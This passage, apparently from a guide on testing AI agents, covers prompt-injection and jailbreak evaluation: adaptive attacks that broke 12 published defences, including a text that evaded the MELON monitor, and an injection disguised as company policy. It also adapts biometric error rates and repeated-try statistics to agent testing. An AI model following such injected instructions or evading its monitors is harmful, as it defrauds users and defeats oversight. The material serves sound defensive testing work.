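A tester writes a fixed attack in advance and sends it unchanged whatever the target does, but revises an adaptive attack according to how the target and its defences respond. Fixed attacks are easy to run and repeat, and they allow a fair comparison between models. The attacks in Uchibeke's study were fixed, since nobody revised the contestants' messages for the 14 models that later received them. The 0.18% rate of unpermitted transfers is therefore weak evidence of what someone who studied one of those models could achieve.

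*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), measured how much adaptation can change the result. The experiment used AgentDojo, a test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking) and gives an agent tools in each. The agent receives a legitimate task from its user and encounters an indirect prompt injection while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the injected instructions.

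CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time.

The testers developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back. Otherwise, the 81% could have reflected wordings that happened to suit the practice tasks. The attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack settings, which the testers had not written them for. An attacker who knows which model a company's system runs on may therefore not need to know the system in detail.

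CAISI also found that attackers' success rates varied widely with their goal. The malicious tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger, sending a stranger a two-factor authentication code, and stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. For the shop, frequent unwanted emails would be a nuisance, but customers could lose their accounts if even a small share of attempts to steal login codes succeeded.

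### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

Results from one model may not hold for other models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce content that its designers forbid. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

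The automated attacks all work in a loop. The attacking program generates candidate texts, tries them on the target, scores the results and uses the scores to write better candidates. The researchers used three versions:

- Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text should help. The researchers found them unreliable against language models.
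- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they come closer to working.
- Search keeps the most promising texts and has a language model write variations on them, much as a breeder selects plants.

For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. The results were as follows:

| How the defence works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
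|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt keeps the model to its task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
| Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate model filters what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| The system runs a hidden test that the attacker is not meant to know about | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

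AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A company that tested only with those attacks would have concluded that it had nearly solved prompt injection.

Many of the successful texts looked like routine office messages. One told the agent that a new company policy required every calendar change to be logged by deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to catch such a message would also block many legitimate ones. The shop would have the same problem with a customer who writes that "the new returns process" requires a change of email address before a refund.

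The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test procedure and those procedures differ. They also set out to learn whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take, and gave themselves large amounts of computing power. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. An evaluator using Common Criteria would still score that effort. An expert who starts from published methods and needs one day and specialised equipment would score about 10 points, just inside the Enhanced-Basic range. For a shop that mainly worries about opportunists, a defence that raises the score needed for a successful attack from 0 to 10 is worth having, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks.

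The results give good reason to doubt protection that depends on a model recognising an attack. They don't cast doubt on fixed rules on the action itself, like the shop's $500 limit, because none of the 12 defences was a rule of this kind.

### Results on later models

Developers have since trained newer models to resist injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year after the AgentDojo test, describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

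Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so even one that rarely fails could fail at least once. The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. A model that fails once in thousands of attempts by determined people is a real improvement on one that fails four times in five, though neither is immune.

CAISI and its partners also tried attacks from the contest on models other than their original targets. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were particularly likely to beat the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with a limited budget could therefore develop attacks on a resistant model and try them on the shop's agent. She should still adapt the ones that fail, because a transferred attack is still a fixed attack.

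### People and software as attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they tried despite having limited information and feedback. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but without the number of attempts, these counts do not show which defence is weaker. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

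In that comparison, a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so one program was compared with a crowd's best result on each scenario. This is good evidence that a company should not rely on a single automated attacker, but it doesn't show that one hired tester would beat the program.

Software is usually cheaper than human testers for repeated tests, because the shop can rerun the same attacks after every change to the prompt. Finding a new attack automatically can still take a lot of computing. One well-known gradient method tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps to find a single string of about 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, roughly the number of attempts in the Gray Swan contest. Human testers cost more per attempt if the shop pays them by the day, but a contest can attract many of them for little money. Uchibeke's contest drew more than 4,000 usable attacks and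 paid at most $1,500 in prizes, because nobody claimed the $5,000 top prize.

A program can test more variations of an attack than a person can. It can try the same false claim with every product, language and refund amount, which a person would tire of long before finishing. But its scoring determines which results it follows up. A program that scores refunds would not follow up a reply that leaks a customer's email address, whereas a person might notice the leak and use it to attack the reset tool.

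People have also been better at finding new ideas, although software can find them too. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs an agent twice, the second time asking it only to summarise the documents it has read. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the documents as containing hidden instructions. Once the search program had this information, it quickly wrote a text telling the model to ignore the hidden instructions if its task was to summarise. Few people would have thought of the strategies that Huang and colleagues generated from Wikipedia articles. The 69% figure dates from 2025. Programs of this kind use language models to write their attacks, so their disadvantage has probably shrunk as those models have improved.

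For the support agent, it makes sense for people to look for new tricks first and for software to then vary and repeat the ones that work. The testers should include someone who knows how fraudsters cheat shops, because a specialist in language models may not think of tricks like returning a box of bricks in place of the product.

### Whether full knowledge is a fair assumption

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. An operator may object that this is unrealistic, because the shop's customers can't read its policy prompt or its filter's code, and most fraudsters are not AI researchers. A test that assumes full knowledge might lead the shop to spend money defending against attacks that no outsider could devise.

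The search program did have advantages that a customer of the shop lacks. When it attacked filters, it received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, so it could tell when it was getting closer to succeeding. A customer sees only a refusal, and he may lose his account after several suspicious claims, while the program could fail thousands of times at no risk.

But keeping a defence secret often protects less than an operator hopes. In tests using Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with full information. Secrecy therefore prevented only about a fifth of the successes, at least for this defence and model. CAISI's attacks also worked in settings they weren't designed for.

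Secrets also leak, often through former staff or suppliers. An attacker can learn a good deal about a policy by submitting claims and noting which ones the agent refuses. In the Instagram takeovers, hackers posted videos of the whole method, so later attackers needed no inside knowledge. A secret that the shop can replace, such as a password, may be worth relying on because the shop can limit the damage after a leak. It can't as easily replace its returns policy or the way its agent reads an identity card.

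Both assumptions are useful to the shop. A test with full knowledge better indicates how well the agent will resist attack once its design is known, and testers don't spend paid days rediscovering the policy. A separate test by people who see only the chat window estimates how much secrecy currently protects the agent. The shop should report the two attack success rates separately and should not use the lower one to justify leaving a known vulnerability open.

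### How long a rating holds

Attack potential measures the effort an attack takes at the time of the evaluation, and that effort can fall later even if the product doesn't change. Common Criteria notes, for example, that people sometimes create attack tools that require little expertise and distribute them freely on the internet. General-purpose AI could reduce the effort needed for many attacks at once by writing messages and producing images for forgers, and by explaining how identity checks work.

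The forged card's rating could fall quickly. Its 13 points include 2 for ten days of preparation and 3 for expertise. If an AI tool lets a layman prepare the card in an afternoon, those 5 points disappear and the total drops to 8. The attack is then rated Basic, and the agent fails every AVA_VAN level. If someone then posts the list of checks online, the 7 points for inside knowledge disappear too, leaving a total of 1.

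AI helps an attacker more with some factors than with others. It can't directly give an outsider a document that only the identity team holds, and it doesn't help him much if the shop accepts reset requests only after a branch visit. Ratings based on access should therefore stay accurate longer than ratings based on skill or time. A tester can show this by dating each rating and recalculating the total for a layman with a capable AI assistant.

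The shop also has an advantage over the makers of the products this method was designed for. GlobalPlatform notes that companies often can't update smart cards once customers have them, so a card's security has to last for years. The shop can change its agent or its enforcement check the same day, provided it learns about the attack before the refunds go out.

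## Error rates taken from biometric testing

A phone with a fingerprint lock should open for its owner and stay locked for someone holding a gelatine copy of the owner's fingerprint, much as the support agent should pay an honest customer and refuse a fraudster. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, defines a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. Testers can use most of these rates on authorising agents, with some changes.

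### Rates for the detector

A biometric system with protection against fakes has a detector, which judges whether a live person is at the sensor, and a matcher, which compares the sample with the owner's stored record. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector takes for genuine use. Testers calculate it separately for each "species" of artefact. ISO/IEC defines a species by its production method, so gelatine fingers made to one recipe form a single species, whoever's prints they carry. For a species with n attacks,

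APCER = 1 − (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Resₙ) / n,

where Res is 1 if the detector flags that attack and 0 if it does not. A detector that flags 88 of 100 gelatine fingers has an APCER of 12% for that recipe.

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) covers the opposite mistake. "Bona fide" describes people using the system in good faith, including those who do it clumsily. For m such presentations,

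BPCER = (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Resₘ) / m,

where Res is again 1 if the detector flags the presentation as an attack. If it flags 60 of 2,000, the BPCER is 3%.

*ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), nlfnorm.cz's Czech edition of the standard, requires a report on a detector to give both rates and prohibits merging them into one figure, such as their average. It allows testers to give the BPCER at a fixed APCER. For example, "BPCER20" is the share of genuine users flagged when the detector misses one attack in 20.

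The standard also has a summary figure for attackers of a given strength:

APCER at attack potential AP = the highest APCER of any species rated AP or below.

Attack potential is a rating of how much effort an attack takes. The standard requires testers to report the error rate for each attack species. Reporting the highest of these rates at a given attack potential is optional, but the standard recommends it for judging how well a detector withstands attackers of that strength.

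### Rates for the whole system

A fake that gets past the detector may still fail to match the owner's record. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) counts only attacks that get through everything:

IAPAR = attacks accepted by the whole system / attacks tried,

again for one species at a time. Older documents call it the impostor attack presentation match rate, or IAPMR.

ID R&D, a company that sells software for detecting fake faces, gives a worked example with 1,000 attacks and 10,000 genuine samples. The detector misses 4 attacks, for an APCER of 0.4%. The matcher rejects one of those 4, so the system accepts 3 attacks, for an IAPAR of 0.3%. The detector also wrongly flags 420 genuine samples and the matcher rejects 5 more, so the system's false reject rate (FRR) is 4.25%.

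The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure that combines the two kinds of error. The relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR) is

RIAPAR(τ) = IAPAR(τ) + FRR(τ),

where τ is the decision threshold, the score a sample must reach for the system to accept it. In ID R&D's example it is 0.3% + 4.25% = 4.55%.

The threshold matters because a manufacturer can choose it. In an example on nlfnorm.cz, a system has an IAPAR of 0% at a strict threshold but rejects 65% of genuine attempts. At a looser threshold, it rejects only 1% of genuine attempts but accepts 41% of attacks. The RIAPAR is 65% at the strict threshold and 42% at the looser one. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 0% IAPAR without mentioning the rejection rate that makes the product unusable.

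### Why testers look at the worst species

ISO/IEC argues against averages using an example of two systems, each tested on 100 presentations of ten species. System1 detects every fake of nine species and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System2 detects 85% of each species. System1 has the better average, but anyone who learns about the tenth species can get past it every time. System1's highest APCER is 100%, compared with 15% for System2.

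The standard treats the maximum error rate as a more reliable guide because attackers will use whichever method within their means is most likely to work, and because they can also use fakes that nobody tested. Attackers who chose their materials at random, or used whatever was easiest to make, would succeed less often than the maximum rate.

ISO/IEC adds that System1 would be the better choice if attackers could not use the tenth species. A shop can sometimes arrange this. If the support agent's weakness is forged identity cards, the shop can stop accepting uploaded cards as grounds for a reset, which eliminates that class of attack and its error rate.

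### The support agent's results

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attacks on the support agent and counts those that end in a refund or reset that the policy forbids.

| Attack class | Attempts | Wrongly approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Forged documents | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Hidden instructions | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Split requests | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |

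She also sends 2,000 legitimate requests, of which the agent refuses 60, or 3%.

An attack class corresponds to a species. Because the tester counted completed actions, each rate in the table corresponds to an IAPAR, and the false refusal rate corresponds to the FRR. APCER and BPCER apply only if the shop has a separate detector, such as a program that inspects uploads for forgery. That program might pass 20 of the 100 forged documents as genuine, and the agent might then refuse 8 of those because the name did not match the account. The detector's APCER would be 20% and the system's IAPAR 12%. The detector's supplier can honestly quote only the 20%, since the shop's own system provided the rest of the protection.

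The 1.9% is a pooled rate, so it depends on the mix of attacks. The next table varies the mix and keeps the agent's four rates fixed.

| Persuasion | Forged documents | Hidden instructions | Split requests | Expected wrongful approvals | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 37.5 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 800 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 700 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 8.7% |

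The highest pooled rate is more than 17 times the lowest, although the rate for the worst class is 12% throughout. A tester can produce a flattering mix without cheating. Software can generate split requests by the hundred, while a convincing forged card takes a person some time to make, so a tester working to a deadline will tend to run more of the attacks that are quick to produce.

A pooled rate is useful for forecasting losses. A shop could weight each class's error rate by that class's share of the fraud attempts in its own records, and the average would be the right figure for next month's budget as long as fraudsters don't change their methods.

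The worst-class rate can be manipulated too, because it depends on how the tester groups attacks into classes. The 100 forged documents might consist of 50 receipts, of which 2 worked, and 50 identity cards, of which 10 worked. As one class, they have a rate of 12%. Splitting them gives rates of 4% and 20%, and the agent's worst-class rate becomes 20%. Biometric laboratories partly solve this problem by defining species by production method. The shop's tester could do the same and separate edited photographs of real cards from wholly generated ones. A tester can also lower the worst-class rate by leaving out the most dangerous class, so the rate should always come with a list of the classes tried.

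The rate also does not measure harm. If the 2% consisted of password resets and the 12% consisted of $20 refunds, the 2% would matter more.

### The agent that refuses everything

An agent that refuses every request has a rate of 0% in all four attack classes, so it would look perfect in a report that left out its 2,000 false refusals.

Both error rates need to come from the same version of the agent. Suppose the results above come from a prompt that asks for one identity document before a reset, and the shop then tries a prompt that asks for two. Forged documents now succeed 2 times in 100, but the agent refuses 240 of the 2,000 legitimate requests because many customers have only one document to hand. The other attack rates stay the same.

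| Setting | Worst attack class | False refusals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Two documents | 2% | 12% | 14% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Approve everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A vendor could advertise the 2% from the strict prompt alongside the 3% from the lenient one, even though no agent has both error rates. The tester therefore has to run the attacks and the legitimate requests with the same prompt, model, tools and enforcement checks. FIDO laboratories, whose pass marks come later in this section, follow a similar rule, in which the manufacturer chooses the threshold before testing starts and it stays fixed.

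The last column of the table is the agent's equivalent of RIAPAR, the sum of the percentage of attacks approved and the percentage of honest customers refused. Any agent that ignores the request scores 100%. For example, an agent that approved 30% of requests at random would approve 30% of attacks and refuse 70% of honest customers. A low sum therefore shows that the agent can distinguish attacks from honest customers, which neither rate can show alone.

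However, the sum is a poor basis for choosing between the two prompts because it gives both errors equal weight. If one request in 1,000 is an attack with a forged document, 100,000 requests contain 100 attacks. The stricter prompt stops ten more of them and turns away about 9,000 more honest customers, yet it has the lower sum. That might be justified for accounts that hold large balances, but hardly for a loyalty card. The shop should consider both rates when it decides, and the standard requires the separate rates alongside RIAPAR.

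A biometric tester can often recalculate the results at different thresholds from scores the system has already produced. This gives a curve, called a detection error trade-off plot, of missed attacks against wrongly flagged users. Most agents produce a decision without a usable score, so the shop's tester has to rerun every request for each prompt she wants to compare. This gives her only a few points, but two or three are usually enough to show how much refusals rise as the attack rate falls.

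### Cases passed to staff

The support agent can also refer a request to staff or ask for more evidence. If referrals count as neither approvals nor refusals, an agent can avoid both kinds of error by referring every request, without deciding any of them.

Biometric systems have a similar outcome when a sensor doesn't respond. The standard requires testers to define in advance what counts as a non-response and to report its rate separately for attacks and for genuine users. In FIDO's tests, a failure to capture a usable sample during an attack counts as a failed attack, but if every attempt in a genuine user's transaction ends this way, the transaction counts as a false rejection.

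For the support agent, a referred attack counts as a success only if the member of staff then approves it. A referred legitimate request counts as a delay, and the tester should report the number of delays and how long they lasted. If the agent sent 400 of the 2,000 legitimate requests to staff, in addition to the 60 it refused, the false refusal rate would still be 3%, but that figure would leave out the one in five legitimate requests that had to wait for a person.

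### Pass marks

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that develops ways of signing in without passwords. It certifies biometric components for devices such as phones, and also services that compare a selfie with an identity document. Version 4.1 of FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) gives these limits:

| Certification | IAPAR, each species | IAPAR, all species together | False rejects | False accepts | People in the accuracy test |
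|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 15% | None | 7% | 1% | 25 |
| BioLevel 1+ | 15% | None | 5% | 0.01% | 245 |
| BioLevel 2 | 7% | None | 7% | 1% | 25 |
| BioLevel 2+ | 7% | None | 5% | 0.01% | 245 |
| Identity verification 1 | 7% | 4% | 7% | 1% | 25 |
| Identity verification 2 | 7% | 4% | 7%, or 5% for a photo read from the document's chip | 0.033% | 100 |

The false accept limits apply to zero-effort impostors. A later passage in the same document swaps the limits for BioLevels 1+ and 2. The table is probably right, because 25 people form only 300 pairs, which is too few to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

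For the attack test, a laboratory recruits 15 people and chooses 14 species of fake, six from the easier Level A and eight from Level B. It makes one fake of each species for each person and presents each of the 210 fakes ten times, giving 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in total. A product can accept at most 22 of the 150 attempts for each species under the 15% limit, or 10 under the 7% limit. An identity verification service must also accept no more than 84 of the 2,100 attempts.

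The pooled limit avoids the problem with the support agent's 1.9% because FIDO requires the same number of tries for each species. A service can meet one limit and fail the other. If it accepted 10 of 150 fakes of every species, it would stay within the 7% limit for each but fail the pooled limit, having accepted 140 of 2,100, or 6.7%. If it accepted 60 of 150 silicone masks and no other fakes, its pooled rate would be only 2.9%, but it would fail the limit on individual species.

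The support agent's worst class, at 12%, would meet the 15% limit but not the 7% one. With equal weights, its pooled rate of 3.75% would just meet the 4% limit. But the shop shouldn't adopt these limits as its pass marks. An attacker must get hold of a phone before trying to fool its sensor, and FIDO separately requires a limit on repeated tries, whereas anyone can open a chat with the support agent. FIDO's tests also concentrate on attacks that need little expertise.

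The limits have changed several times, which suggests that they reflect what the industry could agree on as much as any calculation of acceptable risk. A 2018 draft allowed up to 20% for most species and 50% for the rest. The FIDO Alliance changed the requirement to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% level a year later. A shop can calculate its own limit from the loss it could bear.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover how people prove who they are to US government services. FaceTec, which sells face verification, quoted the second draft of the authentication volume in its comments to NIST. That draft recommended, but did not require, that biometric systems detect presentation attacks and achieve an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 15% in tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. According to FaceTec, the companion draft on checking a new user's identity did require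 detection. The company wanted both volumes to require it, with an IAPAR of zero.

NIST issued that draft in August 2024, received about 2,000 comments and published the final version in August 2025. The 15% is therefore a draft figure, and anyone who has to comply should take the limit, and the number of test subjects and artefacts, from the final version. A requirement of zero would also need a limit on false rejects, because otherwise a supplier could meet it by setting a threshold so strict that few genuine users got in.

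### Injected video

All these tests cover attacks in which someone holds something up to a camera or sensor. A biometric injection attack instead feeds a deepfake or a recording straight into the software, so a product can pass every test in ISO/IEC 30107-3 and still accept an injected video.

Injection attacks are also easier to repeat than presentation attacks, because someone who has found a way to push false data into a system can do it again in volume. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider presentation attacks mostly manual and small in scale.

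FIDO requires suppliers of identity verification to document their protections against injection attacks. The laboratory checks the documents but does not have to attempt an attack. One protection projects coloured lights onto the user's face in a random order, and a video prepared in advance will not show the correct reflections.

Europe has a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099. It includes definitions of biometric data injection attacks, advice on reducing the risk and guidance on drawing up a test plan (iTeh Standards, *Biometric data injection attack detection*). Biometric Update reported that it was the only such specification in operation by mid-2026. The test laboratory iBeta began offering tests against it, up to Level 3, in June (Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, 2026).

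ISO (2025) circulated the first working draft of the proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, in April 2025, and publication is planned for 2027. The standard builds on the European document and will probably score attacks by their complexity. The experts are also discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every test would cover. Some buyers already need evidence. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that NIST's final guidelines introduced requirements for detecting injection, and that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for assessing whether services meet them.

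The working group for the new standard includes specialists in biometrics and IT security, who think about test results differently. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) quotes a specialist who says biometrics relies on statistical analysis of large evaluations, while IT asks "did I get in or not?" Testing an authorising agent requires both approaches. If the shop added a selfie video to its reset procedure, it would need error rates for masks and screens held up to the camera, and a tester to try replacing the camera's output.

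### Wordings have no recipe

No list of attack wordings can be complete. Biometric testers face a milder version of this problem, even though a laboratory can count the 210 fakes in its test set. ISO/IEC points out that age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixing ratio all affect how well a fake finger works, so current materials alone would give tens of thousands of species of fake. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would not apply to new materials.

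FIDO staff approve which species of fake each laboratory uses and try to keep the recipes roughly equivalent, so that a pass from one laboratory means about the same as a pass from another. Testers of agents could also agree on a set of attacks, but it would go out of date faster, because an attacker needs time and materials to make a new species of fake, whereas a language model can write 1,000 new wordings of an attack in an afternoon.

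The rate for each class of attack, and which class is worst, apply only to the named set of attacks and are not fixed properties of the agent. ISO/IEC gives the same caution about fakes: a rate above zero proves only that a species of fake can succeed, and another tester might get a higher or lower rate. The shop can conclude from the 12% that forged documents can work on its agent, but not that its agent is safer than a competitor's that scored 15% against different forgeries. This limit doesn't apply to the false refusal rate, which doesn't depend on attacks.

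FIDO requires testers to check that each fake is good enough to work, for example by trying it on a system with no detector. The shop's tester could check the wording of her hidden instructions the same way, by trying them on a copy of the agent with its defences removed. If an instruction fails even there, perhaps because the upload software strips out white text, its failure against the real agent is no evidence that the model resisted it.

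The other habit is to retry whatever worked. The standard describes testing in two phases, a broad search and then many more tries of each fake that got through. Evaluators sometimes find a "golden fake" that works reliably, which is enough to fail a product under Common Criteria however good its average detection. The shop's equivalent is a wording that works nearly every time, so the tester should report her best single attack separately from the success rate for its class of attack.

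### Attackers who revise mid-conversation

A gelatine finger stays the same from one try to the next, apart from drying out, but a fraudster in a chat reads each refusal and changes his story. One attack can therefore take several messages, and the success rate depends on whether the tester counts conversations or messages. If the tester's 100 forged-document attacks took six messages each, 12 successes are 12% of conversations but only 2% of messages.

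The FIDO Alliance's biometric tests already use a suitable unit, the transaction, which may include several attempts but ends when the system accepts or rejects the user. The equivalent for an agent is a whole conversation, up to a stated maximum length. IAPAR can still be used on this basis, provided that the report also states whether the attacker revised his messages and how many he could send. Honest customers' conversations can be counted the same way. If the agent refuses a customer at first but pays her after she explains herself, the conversation does not count as a false refusal, though she has lost some time.

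APCER is less useful here. It still works for a program that checks one uploaded document at a time, but not for persuasion spread over ten messages, none of which a detector would flag individually.

### Models that change without notice

In a remote FIDO test, the laboratory has sole control of the product, which is sealed in its own software container. The shop, however, usually rents its model from another company, which may update the model or change the filters in front of it at any time. Biometric systems have a similar problem, as ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. But a phone maker knows when it has changed its own sensor, while the shop may not know when its model has changed.

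Each error rate describes only one configuration on the date it was measured. The shop's record should give the model version, prompt and date for each figure, and a rate from before an update shouldn't appear beside a false refusal rate from after it.

Tests that use text are easier to repeat than biometric tests. Biometric detectors often rely on extra sensors whose signals testers generally can't store and play back, so much of the work has to be done by hand each time. The shop can resend its recorded attacks and its 2,000 legitimate requests overnight. A rise in the error rate from 12% to 20% on identical documents would be a clear warning, if it were too large to be chance. A fall would be weaker evidence of improvement, because the recorded attacks do not adapt to changes in the agent.

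### When the right answer is in dispute

A laboratory that makes a fake finger knows it is fake. The shop's tester is just as certain about a card she forged, so the rate for forged documents needs no change. The 0% rate for split requests is less certain. Suppose the agent paid $900 in two instalments in 30 of the 400 attempts, and the tester recorded no violations because the policy had no rule about totals. If the shop's managers say they never meant to allow this, the rate becomes 7.5%, and she should report both figures.

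Staff disagree more about legitimate requests, because these come from real customers rather than from a tester who planted the facts. They may read the policy differently on whether a scratched lid makes a coffee grinder "broken", for example. Suppose they disagree about 25 of the 60 refusals. If the agent was wrong in all 25, the false refusal rate is 60 of 2,000, or 3%. If it was right in all 25, those requests weren't legitimate and are removed from both counts, so the rate is 35 of 1,975, or 1.8%.

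Biometric testing has a similar problem. A manufacturer could define a proper presentation as one with perfectly clean fingers, and a test that excluded everyone else would produce a very low false rejection rate. The standard therefore requires the evaluator to define genuine use and explain the definition. The shop can do the same by having two people label each request independently, before they see what the agent did, and reporting how often they disagreed. The false refusal rate is then a range, as is any sum that includes it, such as RIAPAR. With a worst class of 12%, the support agent's RIAPAR would be between 13.8% and 15%.

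## Repeated attempts, sample size and results of zero

The support agent approved 12% of the tester's forged documents. A fraudster who fails can open another conversation and try again, so his chance of eventually getting a refund or a reset is higher than 12%. The tester's best result was no wrongful approvals in 400 split requests, but 400 attempts can easily miss an attack that works one time in 500.

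### What counts as one try

Suppose 20 testers made the 100 forged-document attacks. Each tester held five conversations of six messages each. The group had ten goals, such as a refund on a particular test order or a reset of a particular test account, and tried each goal in ten conversations. The 12 successes came from seven testers and covered six goals.

| Unit | Successful | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
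| Message | 12 | 600 | 2% |
| Conversation | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| Tester, with five conversations | 7 | 20 | 35% |
| Goal, with ten conversations | 6 | 10 | 60% |

All four rates are correct. The shop can forecast losses by multiplying the rate per conversation by the number of attempts it expects. The rate per tester estimates what share of similarly skilled fraudsters would get through if each had five tries. The rate per goal estimates how often people who want one particular account would get it within ten tries.

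*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published attack success rates usually give the share of goals that the attacker reached, although the name suggests a share of attacks. In one of its examples, the developers of a jailbreak reported 89% success against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. The new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while the older method generated only one response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

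### Success within k tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At 12% a try, five tries all fail with probability 0.88^5, or about 53%, so the fraudster succeeds about 47% of the time.

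| Success rate per try | Within 5 tries | Within 20 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 47% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

The 12% is an estimate. With 12 successes in 100 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 20%, which gives a range of 27% to 67% for the chance of success within five tries.

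The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One repeatedly rewrote a harmful request, and the other wrapped it in layers of science fiction. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 responses and the fiction attack was allowed one. When each was allowed five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points, although the researchers had also reduced its separate searches from five to one. They recommend giving every attack the same number of responses and reporting how failures add up over repeated tries.

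Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that used a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. A fair comparison between a jailbreak and a plain request therefore needs the same number of tries for each.

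Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. If an AI judge wrongly reports success for 1% of failed attacks, then after 100 tries at each goal it will credit the attacker with about 63% of the goals even if the attacker reached none. Nguyen and colleagues asked the same Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests 100 times each. A check for refusal phrases counted at least one success on all 50 requests, while an AI judge did so on 25. The support agent's tester can avoid this problem by counting the payments and resets the agent makes.

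### Why real tries are not independent

The 47% figure depends on the assumption that each try has an independent 12% chance of success. Suppose instead that 12 of the 100 forged documents always fool the agent and the other 88 never do. A fraudster who keeps uploading one of the 100, picked at random, then has a 12% chance of success however often he tries. In a milder case, half the documents have a 24% chance per try and the rest have none, and five tries give a 37% chance of at least one success. For a given average chance per try, differences between documents always lower the chance of success over repeated tries, because many of the extra tries go to documents that are unlikely to work.

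Learning could instead raise the figure well above 47%, because a fraudster who revises his story after each refusal may have a better chance on the fifth try than on the first. The figure falls again if the shop starts to watch his account after two suspicious claims. The formula gives a baseline, and the true figure can be higher or lower.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for unequal chances. They assume that the success rate varies between harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is a large number of tries and α is a number fitted to the data. A low α means that many requests are nearly hopeless. A result after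 n tries predicts the result after N:

success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n / N)^α.

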